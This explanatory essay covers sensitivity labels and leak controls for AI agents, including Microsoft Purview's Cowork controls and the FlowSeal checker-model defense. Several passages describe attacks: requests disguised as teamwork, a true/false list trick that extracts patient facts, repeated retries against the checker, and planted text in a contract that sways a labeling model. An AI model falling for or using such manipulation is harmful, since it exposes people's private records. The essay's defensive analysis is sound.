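Microsoft is giving automatic detection the narrower power to keep an unlabeled file away from the agent Cowork. Microsoft describes Cowork as doing long-running, multi-step work across several apps.

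In a roadmap entry of September 8, Microsoft (2026) announced that companies could apply a single data-protection policy to Copilot and Cowork. The policy can stop Cowork from using labeled files as sources. It can also block users' prompts that contain sensitive details or keep them from going to the Bing search engine. Microsoft planned a preview for September and general release for October. As with the existing Copilot control, Microsoft checks the content of prompts for items such as credit card and passport numbers, but checks files and emails by their labels.

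A payroll file without a label can therefore get past the policy, even though the same salary figures and account numbers might be blocked if a user typed them into a prompt. IDM's *Copilot Gets Sensitive Data Guardrails in Purview* pointed out this gap for companies that haven't labeled their data well. According to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (December 3, 2026), Microsoft now plans to exclude files and emails from Cowork's answers if its tools have already identified them as sensitive. It expects to release both the preview and the finished feature in January 2027.

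This amounts to the higher-of-two rule, with a missing label counted as the lowest. The software doesn't need to write a label on the file, so a false alarm keeps the file out of Cowork's answers but doesn't spread to documents that people make from it.

Default labels could undermine the new control. If it applies only to unlabeled files, as the headline suggests, it wouldn't protect a salary spreadsheet that a template had marked General. A company that had labeled every file General to reach 100% coverage would then get less protection than one that had labeled nothing. The control also can't protect files that the detectors don't recognize.

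Albert Hoitingh, who writes about Microsoft's security tools, expects content checks to make companies less dependent on labeling everything. But Hoitingh (2026) warns in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* that Microsoft's improvements to its detectors will change what existing policies match, and he advises companies to test for unexpected blocks and gaps. An update could stop an agent from reading a file it used yesterday, even though nobody has edited the file or its label.

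### A model that clears messages for release

FlowSeal, a defense that Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, lets a model override a label when an agent tries to send something. It protects a person's private records when an outsider questions that person's assistant or tries to trick it. The labels come from each record's origin, such as the sender of an email or the access list of a document, rather than from a model's guess about what is sensitive.

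Ordinary software tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. It allows messages to recipients the owner has approved and blocks messages to recipients on a blacklist. For any other recipient, it calls a second model, the checker. The checker receives only the protected records and the proposed message, not the conversation in which an attacker may have presented the request as ordinary teamwork. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED.

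If ℓ(*c*) is the label on the content and ℓ(*d*) the label on the destination, the software permits the message when

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or the checker answers SAFE.

The first half is the usual flow-control rule, and the second is declassification by a model. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient unless the checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short because it assumes that every message passes through the check, which leaves only the checker's accuracy in question. The result is still useful because testers looking for leaks can concentrate on one component with two inputs and two possible answers.

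FlowSeal cut leaks of individual items from 52.2% to 0.5% under the attack that disguises a request as shared work. Leaks stayed between zero and 3.3% across all the tests, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defense. In another attack, someone gives the agent a list of true and false facts about a patient and asks it to delete the false ones, leaving only the true ones. The checker can detect this because it can compare the list with the real records. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal cut leaks from this attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defense.

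An attacker who can keep trying can get past a checker that has even a small error rate. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 0.5% of the messages that contain protected information. If the errors are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one message through. A real attacker might need fewer attempts, because they can learn from each refusal which wording to avoid.

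The checker has instructions to block anything derived from a protected record, even if it is harmless. Like permissive label propagation, it can therefore undo label creep but can't correct an over-labeled source. If a source is over-labeled, the owner can approve a recipient for particular records when the agent asks.

### What happens to the guarantee when a model may lower labels

The earlier condition for real secrecy was that every source label admits only people who should have access, or *S*(*d*) ⊆ *T*(*d*). Suppose a person's label on document *d* admits the group *H*(*d*) and the model's label admits *M*(*d*). Taking the stricter of the two admits only people in both groups:

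*S*(*d*) = *H*(*d*) ∩ *M*(*d*).

If a model may raise a person's label but not lower it, the final label is safe whenever the person's label was safe. Even a useless model, or one under an attacker's complete control, could not cause a leak that the person's label would have prevented. This is the best argument for the rule, and it doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. The rule also helps when the person's label admits too many people, since a safe label from the model makes up for the mistake.

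Taking the looser label admits people in either group:

*S*(*d*) = *H*(*d*) ∪ *M*(*d*).

A model that can lower labels can expose documents that employees labeled correctly. If it wrongly lowers the labels on 1% of sensitive documents, an organization with 10,000 of them should expect about 100 to become readable by the wrong people. A wrong SAFE from FlowSeal's checker releases one message, but a wrongly lowered label affects every agent that opens the document until someone corrects it.

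The raise-only rule protects secrecy but reduces access. It increased needless labels from 270 to 333 in the first example, and repeated scans could increase them further. Suppose 70% of a company's harmless documents start as Public, and each yearly scan wrongly raises a random 10% of those that are still Public. After five scans, 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁵ of the harmless documents are Confidential, or about 59%. Real scans would repeat many of the same errors, so the growth would be slower. The company can avoid this growth by storing the model's label in a separate field and replacing it at each scan. A new scan can then correct the model's earlier mistakes without changing the human label.

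### Who answers for the label?

In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton and colleagues argue that an accountable person or body, not a model, has to decide who ought to receive a document, because that decision sets a norm. They expect that even stronger models will make decisions that can change with small differences in wording. Their gate reports the rule behind each decision, so if a nurse is wrongly refused a chart, the clinic can trace the mistake to one label and edit it.

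This argument is strong when someone has made the decision. A clinic manager who says that billing staff may not read discharge summaries can explain why, and patients can complain to her if she is wrong. The argument is weaker for a spreadsheet that got the label General from its template, because no one chose that label. Rules that hold people accountable may also go unenforced. Agencies could dismiss officials for needless secrecy but never seem to.

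A person can also be accountable for a model's labels without reading each document. A records manager might let a model lower the labels on old lunch menus and room bookings, check a sample every month and take responsibility for the error rate. She already does something similar when she approves a classification guide that thousands of people follow. But if one of those bookings reveals a secret merger, nobody will have looked at that file, and it would be a poor answer to tell the people harmed that the error rate was within target.

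Consistency doesn't clearly favor people or models. Employees disagree about labels, while a model that labels the whole archive applies the same habits throughout. Yet when models labeled the clinic's documents again, some access decisions changed. *Privacy Conductor* notes that if a model wrote labels at the moment of each request, the same person could get a record on Monday and be refused it on Tuesday. Storing the labels prevents this but also preserves the model's mistakes. People didn't label the same documents twice in the experiment, so it can't show that they would have been more consistent.

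A model that reads a document to label it can be influenced by what the document says. Suppose a supplier adds a line to a shared contract stating that the company has approved the text for publication. An employee would probably ask who approved it. A model might mark the contract Public, and if it can lower labels, the supplier has in effect declassified the file. If the model can only raise labels, the same trick can only restrict access, but someone may still want that. For example, a manager could add alarming phrases to an embarrassing safety report so that the model marks it Highly Confidential and fewer colleagues see it.

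FlowSeal reduces this risk by keeping the attacker's conversation away from the checker, but it can't eliminate the risk because the checker still reads the records and the proposed message, and an attacker may have written part of either. Shim and colleagues deliberately leave prompt injection out of their tests, so their low leak rates don't show how the checker would respond to instructions addressed to it in a record. *Privacy Conductor*'s gate reads neither the document nor the request, so their text can't directly influence its decision. If a model wrote the labels, though, the document's text could already have influenced them.

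People also need a way to contest a label, as readers of classified documents already have. The case has to go to a person who can overrule the model and knows the facts that the text leaves out. Asking the same model again isn't enough, because the reader learns nothing from a repeated answer, and a different one only gives her a reason to keep asking.

A person reviewing a model's label needs to know why the model chose it. A model could easily give a reason for every document, whereas some officials write only a category code such as "1.4(b)". The model should cite the passage and the guide entry it relied on, because a reviewer can check those, while a fluent explanation may not reflect what led to the label. Sometimes the reason is itself secret. FlowSeal's checker doesn't explain what it blocked, because an explanation could reveal to an attacker what the records contain. An organization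 can resolve this by storing the reason where only the reviewer can read it and telling the requester whom to ask.
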